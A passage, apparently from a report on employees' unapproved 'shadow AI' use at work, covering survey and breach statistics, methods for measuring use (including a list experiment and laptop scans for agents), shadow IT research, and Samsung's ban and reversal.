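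The samples differ even more than the questions. In the Melbourne survey, 31% of workers used AI at least weekly. Lenovo found 70% using it at least a few times a week, and BlackFog found 86% using it at least weekly. Only 1% of Lenovo's respondents never used AI for work, compared with 27% in the Melbourne sample, which included manual workers, shop staff and people at small businesses. AI also spread quickly in the year between the surveys. Use varied by country too. In the Melbourne data, 72% of workers in emerging economies used AI regularly, compared with 49% in advanced ones. In *Shadow AI becomes a massive enterprise liability*, Hale (2026) tells TechRadar readers that a study found "most of us" using unauthorised AI tools at work, but that result depends a good deal on who was surveyed.

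Records of actual use give a much lower figure than the recent surveys. Akamai's *Enterprise AI Usage Risk Report 2026* (2026) uses data from LayerX, a security company Akamai has bought, whose software monitors AI use at its customers. In a typical week 18% of those customers' users wrote an AI prompt, and 41% did in a quarter. LayerX's customers aren't a random sample of employers either, and its software presumably misses what staff do on their own phones. Still, 18% and 86% are far apart for what sounds like the same thing, and people who volunteer for online surveys may well use AI more than their colleagues do.

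Some percentages count conversations or organisations rather than people. In the LayerX records, 47% of AI conversations ran through personal accounts. Of the conversations that used a company email address, 14% were on personal subscriptions outside the company's licence. In total, about 55% of conversations happened outside the employer's contract. The share of employees may be different, because a few heavy users could account for much of the total. The average user had 36 conversations, while the busiest 5% had at least 144 each. The research company Gartner found that 69% of organisations suspected or had confirmed that staff were using prohibited public AI tools, but that would include an organisation of 10,000 that suspected only a dozen people.

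Most of the sponsors sell something that a high figure would help them market. The effect of this is hard to isolate, since Lenovo also sells services but published the lowest range. Commercial interest probably matters more in choosing which result to put in the headline. Reluctance to admit AI use lowers the figures. In PagerDuty's survey, 39% said they would rather use AI without telling anyone than risk hearing that it isn't allowed. Gillespie and colleagues warn that their own figures may be too low for this reason, although their survey was anonymous.

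### Verizon's 45% and MIT's 90%

Verizon's yearly report on data breaches, which security staff quote widely, counts everyone who regularly uses AI on a company device, including people who only use their employer's own chatbot. The *2025 Data Breach Investigations Report* found that 15% of employees "routinely accessed" generative AI on company devices, which PhoneArena's *Ransomware, espionage and data breaches* explains as at least every couple of weeks. The 2026 edition put the figure at 45%. Its wording, quoted in Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Shadow AI continues to expose company IP* (2026), describes these people as regular users of AI "(authorized or not)".

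The mistake began in Verizon's announcement, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026). Its opening summary says employee use of unapproved "shadow AI" tripled to 45%, but the text further down describes the rise from 15% to 45% as a rise in frequent use of AI tools in general. Verdict, a business news site, then reported that the share of employees using shadow AI had jumped from 15% to 45%. The page of benchmark figures for boards also printed the claim, but later withdrew it and explained that no source had connected the series to approval. It now gives BlackFog's 49%.

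Verizon also found that shadow AI has become the third most common non-malicious insider action in its data, with four times the previous year's share. This ranking compares types of data-loss events and doesn't measure the percentage of employees who use shadow AI.

Verizon's figures allow a rough estimate of personal-account use. In the 2025 edition, 72% of regular users had signed in with non-corporate email addresses, and in the 2026 edition, 67% of users were on non-corporate accounts. If both percentages apply to regular users, the share of employees who regularly used personal accounts on company devices was about 11% in the 2025 edition and about 30% in the 2026 edition. Personal-account use is close to what most people mean by shadow AI, though some employers permit personal accounts. This estimate grows almost as steeply as the misquoted series but is about a third lower.

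The other figure comes from *The GenAI Divide*, a 2025 report by Challapally, Pease and colleagues from Project NANDA, a research initiative at MIT. They reported that workers from "over 90% of the companies we surveyed" regularly used personal AI tools for work, while only 40% of companies had bought an official subscription. Between January and June 2025, they reviewed more than 300 publicly disclosed AI initiatives, interviewed representatives of 52 organisations and surveyed 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences.

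The 90% is a share of companies, and a company can count towards it because of a single worker. In a company of 100 people, each with a 5% chance of using a personal AI tool for work, the chance that at least one does is over 99%. A result of 90% is therefore possible whether hardly anybody or nearly everybody in the workforce uses such tools. However, the chart that accompanies the claim labels the 90% as *employees* who use language models regularly. The interview questions in the appendix cover whether people personally use tools such as ChatGPT, and for which tasks, but not whether the employer approved. Challapally and colleagues also acknowledge that organisations willing to discuss their AI projects may differ from those that declined.

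Press coverage made the figure harder to judge. Fortune (2025) described the research as 150 interviews with leaders, a survey of 350 employees and an analysis of 300 deployments, which doesn't match the method in the report. A day later, in the same magazine, *The ‘shadow AI economy’ is booming* (Lichtenberg, 2025) gave the report's numbers, but its headline claimed that most of the workers were "hiding it from IT". The report's phrase was "often without IT knowledge or approval". The 90% is reasonable evidence that personal AI tools had reached nearly every company these researchers spoke to by early 2025, but it doesn't measure how many of any one employer's staff use them.

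### How an organisation can count its own use

Published figures vary so widely that the invented firm will learn more from its own records. It first has to choose what to count. A workable definition of unapproved use is "in the past month, used for work an AI tool or account that is not on the firm's approved list". This includes the handler with the free personal account but not the one who misuses the approved chatbot, so the firm would need a separate count for misuse.

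Six sources can contribute, and each of them leaves something out.

| Source | What it shows | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymous survey | Use on any device, the tasks, and the kinds of data | People who don't reply, don't remember or don't admit it |
| Network records | Which AI services company devices contact, and how often | The purpose, often the account, and anything away from the company network |
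| Sign-in records | Who uses which service through a company account | Personal accounts |
| Expense claims | Subscriptions that staff charge to the firm | Free tools, and subscriptions that staff pay for themselves |
| Permissions granted to outside apps | AI apps that can read company email, files or calendars | Text that people paste by hand |
| Checks on devices | AI programs, browser extensions and agents on company computers | Personal devices, and much that runs only between checks |

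An anonymous survey is the only one of the six methods that can cover phones and home computers. It works better if it asks which tools people used and through which kind of account. The firm can then compare the answers with its approved list, so employees don't have to know what is approved. A separate question can ask whether they believed the use was allowed. If many people used an unapproved tool believing it was allowed, the firm has a communication problem that it can address before considering new controls.

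Network records show the scale of AI use well, but a short list of AI services will cover most of the traffic and miss most of the tools. In the LayerX data, more than a fifth of staff on average used each of the four most popular AI applications, fewer than 5% used any one application ranked below tenth, and almost nobody used the thirtieth. A committee is least likely to have heard of these rarely used applications.

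Searching expense claims is quick but finds few AI users. In the Melbourne survey, 70% of AI users used free public tools and only 18% paid for one, so a search would miss most of them even if everyone who paid had claimed the money back. The claims are still useful because they identify particular people who needed a tool enough to pay for it and who could explain why.

The firm can check a survey result against its own record of permissions. When an employee lets an AI app read the company mailbox, the company's account system normally logs the permission, and an administrator can list all of them. In BlackFog's survey, 51% of respondents said they had connected AI tools to work systems without approval. If the invented firm's log shows 400 employees with such permissions instead of the 5,100 implied by the survey, then either its staff are unusual or many respondents said yes without much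 thought.

The records are more useful together. Suppose network records show 4,500 employees reaching AI services in a month, and sign-in records show that 2,000 of them used the approved tool through a company account. The other 2,500 are a first estimate of unapproved use. This estimate could be too high, because some of them may only have opened a page and left. It could also be too low, because some of the 2,000 also use a personal account and neither record covers phones.

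Comparing the survey with network records also shows when the survey has failed. If 15% of staff say they used AI in the past month but network records show 45%, staff don't trust the promise of anonymity. The firm should have an outside company collect the answers when it repeats the survey. The firm needs only totals for all of this. Privacy law governs which records an employer may keep about named individuals.

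### A list experiment

Some employees won't admit unapproved use even anonymously. A list experiment lets them report it indirectly, by saying how many items on a list apply to them but not which ones. Social scientists use the method for subjects such as vote-buying that people underreport when asked directly.

The invented firm chooses 1,000 employees at random and splits them, again at random, into two groups of 500. Everyone reads a list of statements and gives only the *number* that are true of them, without indicating which. One group reads four harmless statements:

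- I worked from home at least once last week.
- I attended a training course in the past month.
- I have visited another of the firm's offices this year.
- I usually eat lunch at my desk.

The other group reads the same four statements plus a fifth: "In the past month I used an AI tool or account for work that the firm has not approved." If an employee answers "3", the firm can't tell whether the fifth statement is one of the three.

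Suppose that the group with four statements averages 2.1 and the group with five averages 2.5. Because the firm formed the groups at random, they should be alike on the harmless statements apart from chance. The extra 0.4 must come from the fifth statement. Each person adds either 0 or 1 for that statement, so an average of 0.4 means that it is true of 40% of them. If answers in each group have a standard deviation of 1, the uncertainty is

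standard error = √(1²/500 + 1²/500) ≈ 0.063

95% margin = 1.96 × 0.063 ≈ 0.12

The estimate is therefore 40%, give or take about 12 points, or between 2,800 and 5,200 of the firm's employees.

That is a wide range. If the firm asked the same 1,000 people directly and 40% said yes, the margin would be only 3 points. The list experiment is less precise because most of the variation in people's answers comes from the other items on the list, such as lunch and training courses. Halving the margin would take four times as many people, or 4,000 replies from a workforce of 10,000. The method is too imprecise to compare departments, because the margin is 39 points with 50 people in each group.

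The firm can also ask a third random group of 500 directly, in an ordinary anonymous survey. If 25% admit to unapproved use, the 15-point gap between that and the earlier estimate estimates the share of staff who conceal it. The margin of error on that gap is about 13 points, so the firm could say that some staff are hiding their use but not how many.

The method depends on people believing that it protects them, and sometimes it doesn't. Anyone for whom all five statements are true has to answer "5", which reveals that the sensitive one is true of them, so the harmless statements should include one that is true of almost nobody. Staff may also notice that the sensitive statement stands out and lower their answer. As a partial check, the firm can compare the share of people answering "2 or fewer" in the two groups. Adding a statement can only raise a person's count, so this share should be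 no higher in the group with five statements than in the group with four. If it is clearly higher, people are not counting honestly and the firm should discard the result.

### Looking for agents on laptops

An AI agent is harder to find than a chatbot in a browser. Its network traffic can look like any other encrypted connection. An inventory of installed software includes commercial agents but can miss an agent that is just a script of a few dozen lines, which nobody installed. Agents are already common among software developers. Canale and Soulis cite a security vendor that measured nearly 10,000 developers' environments and found at least one connector for AI tools in about half of them.

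In November 2026 the same two researchers published a test of whether software on Windows laptops can detect unapproved agents. Their program, Agent Detector, scans a computer every hour without reading the content of anyone's work. It combines clues such as which programs contact AI services, whether those programs also run commands, and what is installed or configured. It compares them with a catalogue of 39 tools and 184 AI service addresses. When it finds an agent, it shows a notice that the user has to acknowledge, but it doesn't block anything.

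The test used 12 synthetic agents, written for it in three programming languages. They ran on a single workstation, along with three other AI components and nine harmless workloads, and everything was repeated five times. The test also included "behavioural twins", each of which is the same program as an agent except that it talks to an ordinary online service instead of an AI model. The twins matter because a lot of legitimate software connects to the internet and runs commands, including the tools developers use to install packages.

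Two simple detection rules that considered only behaviour falsely flagged every twin. Agent Detector flagged none of the twins and detected every agent in most runs. Checking which service a program connected to made the difference. A scan took about 0.15 seconds, so hourly scans would take almost no computing time.

Each scan detected only about one in three agents that run intermittently. If each scan had an independent one-in-three chance, eight scans in a working day would find an agent that is active on and off all day about 96% of the time. An agent that runs for an hour once a week, and so meets one scan a week, would be found within four weeks about 80% of the time. A firm that scans its laptops once and reports the total will therefore report too few agents. It is better to count the distinct laptops on which an agent appeared over a month or more.

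The researchers say their test is too small to rank detectors. They also wrote the agents their program had to find, and employees' agents will be more varied. A test on one workstation can't show how many false alarms a whole company would get. The invented firm's 10,000 laptops would produce 80,000 scans in an eight-hour day. If one scan in a thousand gave a false alarm, staff would see 80 mistaken notices a day and would soon learn to dismiss them.

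The scan also doesn't show whether anybody approved an agent. A developer's permitted coding agent looks the same as one a colleague installed without asking, so somebody has to compare every laptop on the list with the register.

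## Finding out why employees go around approval

Suppose the invented firm's records suggest that about 2,500 employees use AI without approval. The firm still needs to know why they do it before it can choose a remedy. Staff who have never heard of the rule need a clearer rule, staff who gave up on the committee need a quicker committee, and staff whose approved chatbot can't read a scanned letter need a better chatbot. Researchers have studied the older form of this problem, shadow IT, for about two decades, mostly by interviewing people about spreadsheets, home-made databases and cloud services.

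### What two decades of shadow IT research found

*Causing factors, outcomes, and governance of Shadow IT and business-managed IT* (Klotz, Kopper and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 107 academic works published between 2000 and August 2018. It sorted the causes of shadow IT into enablers, which make it easy for people to go around the IT department; motivators, which make them want to; and missing barriers, which leave nothing to stop them.

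| Group | Cause | Share of the 107 works that discuss it |
|---|---|---|
| Enabler | Technology is easy to obtain and use | 21% |
| Enabler | Staff have the skills | 17% |
| Motivator | Official systems fall short | 41% |
| Motivator | The IT department doesn't understand or meet the unit's needs | 41% |
| Motivator | Ambition, or colleagues' example | 30% |
| Motivator | The IT department is slow | 21% |
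| Motivator | Staff expect lower costs | 19% |
| Motivator | Business conditions are uncertain | 10% |
| Motivator | The IT department lacks skills or staff | 7% |
| Motivator | The business unit has lost power | 4% |
| Missing barrier | Rules are absent or weak | 12% |
| Missing barrier | Staff don't know the rules or the risks | 8% |

These percentages show what researchers wrote about, which may differ from what is common among employees. Few works discuss ignorance of the rules, yet one reviewed study found that 80% of employees who broke IT standards didn't know it. Most of the works are qualitative, and 22 of the 107 contain no new data.

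In one of the 107 studies in the review, Haag and colleagues found no difference between users and non-users of shadow systems in how useful they thought the official system was. This complicates the most popular explanation, that people turn to shadow systems because the official one is poor. Haag and colleagues doubted that improving the official system would stop people using others. An organisation that improves its approved chatbot could likewise find that employees keep using unapproved ones.

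Of the works Klotz and colleagues reviewed, a third report higher productivity and a quarter report innovation. A third report security or privacy risks, and 15% report dependence on the one or few people who built a system. A manager's job partly determines which of these effects they notice. In one reviewed study, all ten IT managers mentioned security threats, but only four of the ten business managers did. The invented firm would get a lopsided account of shadow AI if it asked only its security staff.

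The review's most useful distinction for a committee is between shadow IT and business-managed IT. In both, a business unit runs its own technology. The unit runs shadow IT covertly and business-managed IT openly, in agreement with the IT department, so the same spreadsheet can be either. While a system is hidden, an organisation can take only general measures, such as writing policies, training staff, improving official tools and monitoring. Once someone finds it, the organisation can decide what to do about that system.

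### A shadow system that worked

In *Shadow Systems*, Behrens (2009) studied one such system, Webfuse, at Central Queensland University in Australia, where Behrens worked. One of the university's faculties started it in 1996 to support teaching. Behrens interviewed 17 people, including Webfuse's developers and users, managers in the university's IT division, and senior executives.

Staff valued Webfuse most for uploading students' final results to the university's central system. An academic could click twice and read a list of errors, instead of searching a report line by line, sometimes for 2,000 students, and risking missing some. An administrator who mentioned a problem to a Webfuse developer soon had a new function to deal with it, but a manager of the central system admitted that requests from its users could take weeks, months or years, and sometimes never got a response.

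In August 2003, senior managers heard that Webfuse was showing wrong information and ordered parts of it shut down immediately. Many staff relied on those parts to run their courses. After academics protested, it emerged that the person who reported the fault had misunderstood, and the managers reversed the order.

The university later moved Webfuse and its support team into the IT division. The division gave teaching needs a low priority and put the team on other projects, and by the time Behrens wrote, many people expected the system to die. The transfer put Webfuse under official control but removed the quick response that had made people choose it, which shows how a takeover can recreate the original problem. Behrens describes one popular system at the author's own employer, so the case can't show how often shadow systems deserve such loyalty.

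### What happens after somebody finds a system

*Leaving the Shadow* (Fürstenau, Rothe and Sandner, 2020) compared 27 shadow systems at 17 organisations based in Germany and Switzerland. It drew on 35 interviews with 29 people, including developers, users, IT managers and consultants, and looked for combinations of conditions that led to each of four outcomes.

| Outcome | Systems | Typical conditions |
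|---|---|---|
| Phased out, with nothing in its place | 4 | Technical and human weaknesses, few users, an unimportant task |
| Replaced by another system | 11 | Technical and human weaknesses, a task the organisation needed |
| Continued, run by the IT department | 4 | A sound system, many users, an important task, strict IT rules |
| Continued, run openly by the business unit | 8 | A sound system, an important task, relaxed IT rules, a weak or overloaded IT department |

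A technical weakness might be an outdated platform, and a human one might be reliance on a single employee or on a vendor that could disappear. One kind of weakness alone usually didn't end a system. A recycling firm phased out its truck computers because they had both. They ran on ageing software with little capacity, and the company developing the system went bankrupt. A reinsurance company's disaster simulation had neither, so the unit that built it kept it, with the IT department's knowledge.

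Whether a system survived therefore depended largely on its quality, and who ran it depended partly on how strict the rules were. Trust between the IT department and the business unit mattered most when a system was replaced. At an IT services firm, an employee had built a planning database whose chaotic structure led to planning failures. The firm involved the employee in building the replacement instead of blaming them, and gained someone who knew the work.

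Fürstenau and colleagues found distrust in 18 of the 22 systems that fitted a pattern. They studied only units that had shadow systems, so this finding can't show that distrust causes shadow systems. For most systems they had only one person's account, they could include only systems that people were willing to discuss, and some patterns are based on two or three cases. A committee can use the conditions as questions to ask about a tool it has just found, but shouldn't treat them as probabilities. An earlier article by the same three researchers, *Shadow Systems, Risk, and Shifting Power Relations in Organizations* (2017), warns that bringing shadow systems back under central control may not prevent new ones if the causes remain.

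### Why careful people break rules

Security researchers have asked a similar question about passwords, encryption and software updates. For *The Compliance Budget*, Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008) interviewed 17 employees of two large companies about why they did or didn't follow security policies. Their decisions depended mainly on the drawbacks and benefits of complying for them personally, both real and expected. Employees will put only so much effort into their employer's security, and compliance drops once they reach that limit. Slides on the idea, *Designing for the Human Element in Security*, add that the burden builds up across tasks, and that people's perception of it matters more than its measurable size.

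The "budget" is a metaphor drawn from a few interviews, and nobody can say how large it is. But it suggests that an AI approval form competes with every other security demand on the same employee. Beautement and colleagues recommend using the budget where compliance matters most.

Suppose the proposal form takes the complaint handler two hours, the chatbot saves ten minutes a letter, and the handler deals with five letters a day. The handler would make up the time spent on the form after twelve letters. But if the decision takes a month, the handler writes about 100 letters without the chatbot and loses nearly 17 hours, about eight times as long as the form took. Shortening the form without shortening the wait would therefore change little. The main benefit of asking for approval, a lower chance of a leak, goes to the customers and the firm.

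Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse (2014), in *Learning from "Shadow Security"*, analysed interviews with 118 employees of a multinational company in the US and UK. All 118 knew the information they handled was important, and 108 described steps they took to protect it. Many still broke rules. The researchers had found three reasons: people didn't know the risk or the rule, following the rule took too much time, or following it was impossible because the official mechanism didn't work for their task.

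Some of these employees had made up their own protection. The researchers call this "shadow security", in which staff who think they can't comply with the official policy devise an alternative they consider reasonably safe. A handler who deletes customers' names before pasting letters into a personal chatbot account is doing the same thing. Other details in the letter may still identify the customer, but the handler has shown the firm that the task doesn't need the names. Its privacy staff would want to know that before they set conditions for an approved tool.

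The company recruited volunteers through its newsletter, so careless employees may be underrepresented.

### What employees say, and who breaks the rules

Van Acken, Jansen and colleagues (2024), in *Who is the IT Department Anyway*, surveyed 450 employees at a large professional services firm in the Netherlands and interviewed 32. Ten interviewees had used unapproved technology because they needed a function the official tools lacked, eight out of habit, five as a workaround to finish a task, and four because a client required it. Seventeen weren't familiar with the policy on unapproved technology.

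Staff at the firm could submit an application to an online service desk, which approved it if it passed checks on licences, vendors and compliance. Even people who knew the policy rarely did this. One manager didn't know who the IT department was and feared a refusal, saying that "by approaching IT, you enter a negotiation you need to win". A refusal would have left the manager unable to do a client's project that needed the tool. A faster service desk wouldn't help much unless people also expected approval.

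In client projects, senior managers reported using unapproved conferencing tools more often than the firm's overall pattern would predict, and junior staff less often. The researchers found no significant difference between ranks in the use of home-made solutions or private devices. The gap in conferencing tools may have more to do with senior managers' jobs than their attitudes, since they talk to clients more. Either way, training aimed at new recruits would miss much of the problem.

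The reasons for unapproved AI use look much the same. Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues (2026), in *From Frontier to Shadow AI*, interviewed 32 executives and managers at 27 Australian communications, energy and water organisations between December 2025 and April 2026. Leaders at 26 of the organisations reported unapproved AI use. They thought staff wanted to save time on drafting and summarising and found public tools more capable than the approved ones, or available sooner. Some organisations hadn't paid for an approved tool, and others planned their technology spending four or five years ahead. Where the rules were unclear, staff relied on their own judgement, and some took executives' enthusiasm for AI as permission to experiment.

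These are managers' explanations of other people's behaviour, though at least one interviewee had used unapproved AI to prepare a technical report. Other interviewees said that administrators who could install anything did so without seeking approval. At the invented firm, some of the people who run the approval procedure may have avoided it themselves, and so may know a good deal about why others do.

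Fear of being judged fits the older research less well. Webfuse's users defended it in public, and some enjoyed using it to defy the IT division. Surveys of concealment suggest that AI users are more often secretive. Canale and Soulis cite the 2024 Microsoft and LinkedIn survey, in which 52% of people who used AI at work were reluctant to admit using it for their most important tasks. They may have feared that a manager would think less of their work, or that they would be caught breaking a rule. The figure doesn't separate these fears, and a more permissive policy would remove only the second.

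### Where the comparison with shadow IT breaks down

Webfuse, a shadow system, had a support team, data and other people who depended on it. Such systems often come to light when an organisation restructures, replaces its main software or calls for help after a failure. The complaint handler's chat is harder to discover because no one else depends on it and it never needs repair. If the handler resigns, nothing stops working, so the firm avoids the risk of relying on one person but also loses the event that might have revealed the use.

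The firm also has little to take over except the handler's method, meaning the instructions the handler typed and the way they checked the result. The summary is in the customer's file, and the conversation is in a personal account that the firm can't open. Of the four outcomes in Fürstenau and colleagues' study, only replacement applies easily here, because the team can do the same task through a company account.

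Sometimes employees haven't gone around approval. Several of the Australian leaders said that vendors had switched on AI features in software their organisations already used. Staff could then use AI in an approved product, with data they were allowed to see, for purposes nobody had assessed. This isn't quite shadow IT, because the IT department had approved the product. Blaming staff would make no sense when an administrator could have reviewed the feature or turned it off.

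The comparison works better for things that employees build. Some leaders told Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues that staff had set up their own systems for searching company documents with a language model. Managers learned of these systems only when the builders wanted to share them, much as they learn about popular spreadsheets. The same leaders reported no unapproved AI agents. That may be accurate for cautious infrastructure companies, but managers would have trouble noticing a small script on somebody's laptop.

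### When tools make tools

Agents add a possibility that shadow IT research had no reason to consider, because an agent can create scripts, automations and connectors that nobody approved, and some of these may create more. Canale and Soulis describe this with a simple model. In the older kind of shadow IT, staff adopt some new tools each month and the organisation loses some, because it removes them or people abandon them. The number of tools rises until the losses equal the additions:

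ceiling = new tools per month / monthly retirement rate

If the invented firm's staff adopted 500 unapproved tools a month and 5% of existing tools disappeared each month, the total would settle at 10,000, or one per employee, because 500 tools would then disappear each month as 500 were added.

With agents, staff create tools faster and the tools themselves multiply. If *m* is the number of further tools that the average existing tool produces in a month without a person's involvement, the ceiling becomes

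ceiling = new tools per month / (monthly retirement rate − *m*)

In Canale and Soulis's illustrative figures, every employee eventually uses an unapproved agent and creates one tool every two months, which adds 5,000 tools a month at the invented firm. Their other figures imply that *m* is 10%, as it would be if one tool in ten were itself an agent and each of those made one more tool a month. With 5% retired each month, tools multiply faster than they are retired, so there is no ceiling. The total eventually grows by about 5% a month and doubles roughly every 14 months. If the firm raises retirement to 15%, the ceiling returns at 5,000 / (0.15 − 0.10) = 100,000 tools, or ten per employee, which is still ten times the older level.

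The ceiling rises sharply as *m* approaches the retirement rate. With retirement at 15%, raising *m* from 10% to 14% lifts the ceiling from 100,000 tools to 500,000. Cutting the number of people who use unapproved agents by four-fifths would lower any ceiling by four-fifths, but there would still be no ceiling where *m* exceeds the retirement rate.

Nobody has measured how fast agent-made tools create further tools without a person involved, so nobody knows whether any organisation is near the threshold. Canale and Soulis acknowledge this and add that real growth would be limited by employees' attention, computing budgets and the number of useful tasks. The model also treats a script that somebody ran once and forgot the same as an agent that reads the company mailbox every hour. Most small scripts probably fall out of use quickly, which would raise the retirement rate without any effort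 by the firm.

A firm could estimate the missing number itself by taking 50 agents found by its laptop scans and recording for a month which new scripts, scheduled jobs or connectors each one creates without a person asking. If one tool in ten is an agent and 5% of tools disappear each month, the firm reaches the threshold when the average agent makes one new tool every two months. A tool the firm hasn't found disappears only if it is abandoned, so the firm's control over the retirement rate also depends on its scans.

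### How to diagnose the cause

**Confidential interviews** show why people act as they do, and Kirlappos and colleagues' arrangements are worth copying. Outside researchers interviewed each participant for about 50 minutes, and participants received the equivalent of $40. The company's head of information security encouraged staff to take part and promised that nobody would identify them or follow up. The company received only aggregated results. The interviewers asked about people's experience of the security policies without pressing them to confess violations. At the invented firm, a good opening question would be "What happened the last time you needed a tool that we don't supply?" Asking about a particular occasion makes it harder to answer with a general excuse such as "productivity".

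**An amnesty** is a fixed period in which staff can declare unapproved tools without punishment. It reaches people that interviews miss, and Klotz and colleagues note that supporting shadow IT may encourage employees to ask the IT department for help. The declaration should take a few minutes and cover the tool, the task, the data and the reason the person didn't ask. The firm should promise not to discipline anyone for what they declare and to decide on each tool by a stated date. It shouldn't promise that every use can continue, or that it will keep quiet about a leak of customers' data, which privacy law may oblige it to report. It should also check who depends on a tool before shutting it down, which the university failed to do. If only 60 people declare a tool when the records suggest 2,500 users, staff don't believe the promise.

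**Refused and abandoned proposals** are the easiest evidence to collect, because the firm already has them. Somebody should call each proposer from the past year and ask how the team does that task now. If 25 of 40 teams are doing the task anyway through personal accounts, the committee's refusals and delays have in most cases removed the use from its register without stopping it. FinCo's frustrated teams would probably have said they were doing this too. Help-desk requests for tools the firm doesn't offer can identify more people to call.

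The answers should lead to different remedies:

| Cause | What the firm would find | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Staff don't know the rule | People describe their use openly and are surprised that it isn't allowed | A short list of approved tools and the data each may receive |
| No approved tool does the job | Many declarations concern the same task | A tool or feature for that task |
| Asking takes too long | People withdrew proposals, or asked once and never again | A faster route for low-risk uses |
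| Staff expect a refusal | Teams with many declared tools have submitted few proposals | Published decisions with reasons, and somebody to consult informally first |
| Habit | People use personal accounts for tasks the approved tool does well | Help with moving their saved work to the company account |
| Managers or clients expect it | Use rises with seniority or around client deadlines | Rules that managers follow themselves, and contracts that settle whose tools to use |
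| Fear of being judged | Anonymous surveys show much more use than people admit to their managers | Managers who describe their own use, and a clear statement about how AI use affects appraisals |
| A vendor switched on a feature | Many people start using it on the same day | A review by the administrators, with no blame for staff |

Firms are most likely to misuse training as a remedy. It helps people who don't know the rule, but 23 of van Acken and colleagues' 32 interviewees named data leaks as a risk of unapproved technology, and some of them described using it anyway. One said they had a good idea of what they should do but didn't always do it. Klotz and colleagues report that raising awareness of the risks may not reduce shadow IT. For people who already know the rule, another course would only use up more of the patience that Beautement and colleagues describe.

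Most employees will have more than one reason for going around approval, and they may give the most respectable one first. The firm can test an explanation by fixing one cause in a few departments for three months and changing nothing in the others. If it gives those few departments a clear list of approved tools, and staff can name the tools but use their personal accounts as often as before, then not knowing what was approved wasn't the main cause.

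## Choosing between banning AI tools and supplying one

An employer whose staff use unapproved AI tools can forbid the tools in a policy, block them on its network and laptops, let staff keep using them, or buy a tool and give everyone an account.

| Choice | Risk | What the employer can see | Work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban by policy | Falls only as far as people obey | Very little, because staff have a reason to hide their use | Staff who obey lose the time AI saved them |
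| Block technically | Falls on company devices, and some use moves to phones | Attempts from company devices | Harmless uses stop along with harmful ones |
| Tolerate | Company data goes to vendors under consumer terms | Network records, and whatever people will talk about | Nothing changes, and good methods stay with the individuals who found them |
| Supply a tool | A contract covers the data, but staff can still misuse the tool or trust a wrong answer | Everything done through company accounts | Depends on whether the tool does the job |

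An employer can combine these, for example by supplying one chatbot and blocking the others.

### Samsung's three-year ban

Samsung Electronics has tried most of these choices. At first it let engineers use ChatGPT to help fix source code, according to KED Global's *Spooked by data leak, Samsung bans use of ChatGPT, other AI tools*. Then, in the spring of 2023, three engineers gave the chatbot confidential source code, algorithms for detecting defects and a meeting transcript within about twenty days, as Bello and Hastings recount in *Governing Bring Your Own AI* (2026). One wanted help with a faulty database and another wanted quick minutes, according to Gordon (2023), in *Samsung threatens to fire employees if they leak data to A.I. chatbots*. These were ordinary tasks, and Samsung had approved the chatbot without controlling what employees entered into it, so this wasn't really a case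 of shadow AI.

The Samsung division that makes phones and appliances responded to the leaks with a notice on 28 April restricting generative AI, as The Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Electronics Announces Internal Work Support Solution, Banning ChatGPT Use* reports. Samsung warned staff that they could be fired for breaking its security rules, and later described the ban as temporary. The chip division, where the leaks had happened, was less strict, cutting back its use of generative AI sharply but not banning it outright.

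Samsung promised its own tools instead. In June 2023 the chip division planned to have a language model at least as capable as GPT-3.5 within the year, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Electronics to Introduce Customized AI Replacing ChatGPT Within This Year*. OpenAI had released GPT-4 three months earlier, so staff with a personal subscription could already use a better model than the minimum Samsung was aiming for.

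Samsung then loosened its restrictions in stages. Several Samsung companies relaxed them early, mainly outside product development and under separate security procedures, according to SamMobile. In April and May 2026, the device division tested ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude with 2,500 employees and decided to give access only to people who had completed security training, Digital Today reports. The division opened all three tools to staff on 12 June, according to Nam (2026), in *Samsung Electronics to introduce ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude in operations*. Nine days later, OpenAI's *Samsung Electronics brings ChatGPT and Codex to employees* (2026) announced accounts for every Samsung Electronics employee in Korea and for the device division worldwide. By August, a chip unit was using Anthropic's coding tool, according to Shaik (2026), in *Samsung’s chip division is using Claude AI to speed up development*.

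Samsung's temporary ban lasted just over three years. The company cited choice of tools and competitiveness as its reasons for ending it. Accounts of the reversal describe what Samsung permitted but little of what its staff did during the ban, so they don't show whether the ban prevented more leaks or moved them to employees' phones.

### What IBM's breach figures can and can't show

The usual figures for the cost of unapproved AI come from a yearly study that IBM sponsors. For IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025), the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, interviewed 3,470 people at 600 organisations that had suffered a data breach between March 2024 and February 2025. One in five said they had had a security incident involving shadow AI, and another 11% weren't sure. Because every organisation had been breached, the one-in-five figure isn't an estimate for employers in general.

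The much-quoted $670,000 is the difference in average breach cost between organisations with a lot of shadow AI and those with little or none. This may not be what shadow AI itself adds, because organisations with a lot of it probably differ in other ways. Suppose that complicated computer systems add $1 million to the cost of a breach and shadow AI adds nothing. If 87% of the organisations with a lot of shadow AI have complicated systems, compared with 20% of the other group, the difference would still be $670,000.

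IBM also compared breaches that involved shadow AI with the global average, and that difference was only about $200,000 ($4.63 million against $4.44 million). This figure comes from a list of 30 factors, none of which is a ban on AI tools. IBM examined each factor in isolation, so the figure doesn't separate shadow AI from complicated systems either. On the same list, the added cost of "adoption of AI tools" is about $194,000, almost as much as shadow AI. Both figures probably partly reflect the kind of organisation that uses a lot of AI, so their similarity isn't good evidence that supplying a tool is nearly as expensive as leaving people to find their own.

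IBM (2026) studied 602 organisations breached between March 2025 and February 2026 and found an average cost of $4.99 million per breach. Shadow AI was involved in 43% of security incidents, more than double the previous year's share, and those breaches cost more than before, according to Cybersecurity Dive (2026). Better detection probably explains only part of the increase, because the 2025 figure would have been 31% even if every organisation that was unsure whether it had had such an incident did have one. But AI use was also spreading, and as more staff use it, more breaches will involve it whether or not it caused them.

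These figures are a reason to look for unapproved AI, but they don't show whether a ban or a supplied tool would have reduced the cost of a breach. In the 2025 study, 37% of organisations had a policy for governing AI, and a third of those regularly checked for unapproved tools, which comes to only about one organisation in eight.

### When Italy blocked ChatGPT

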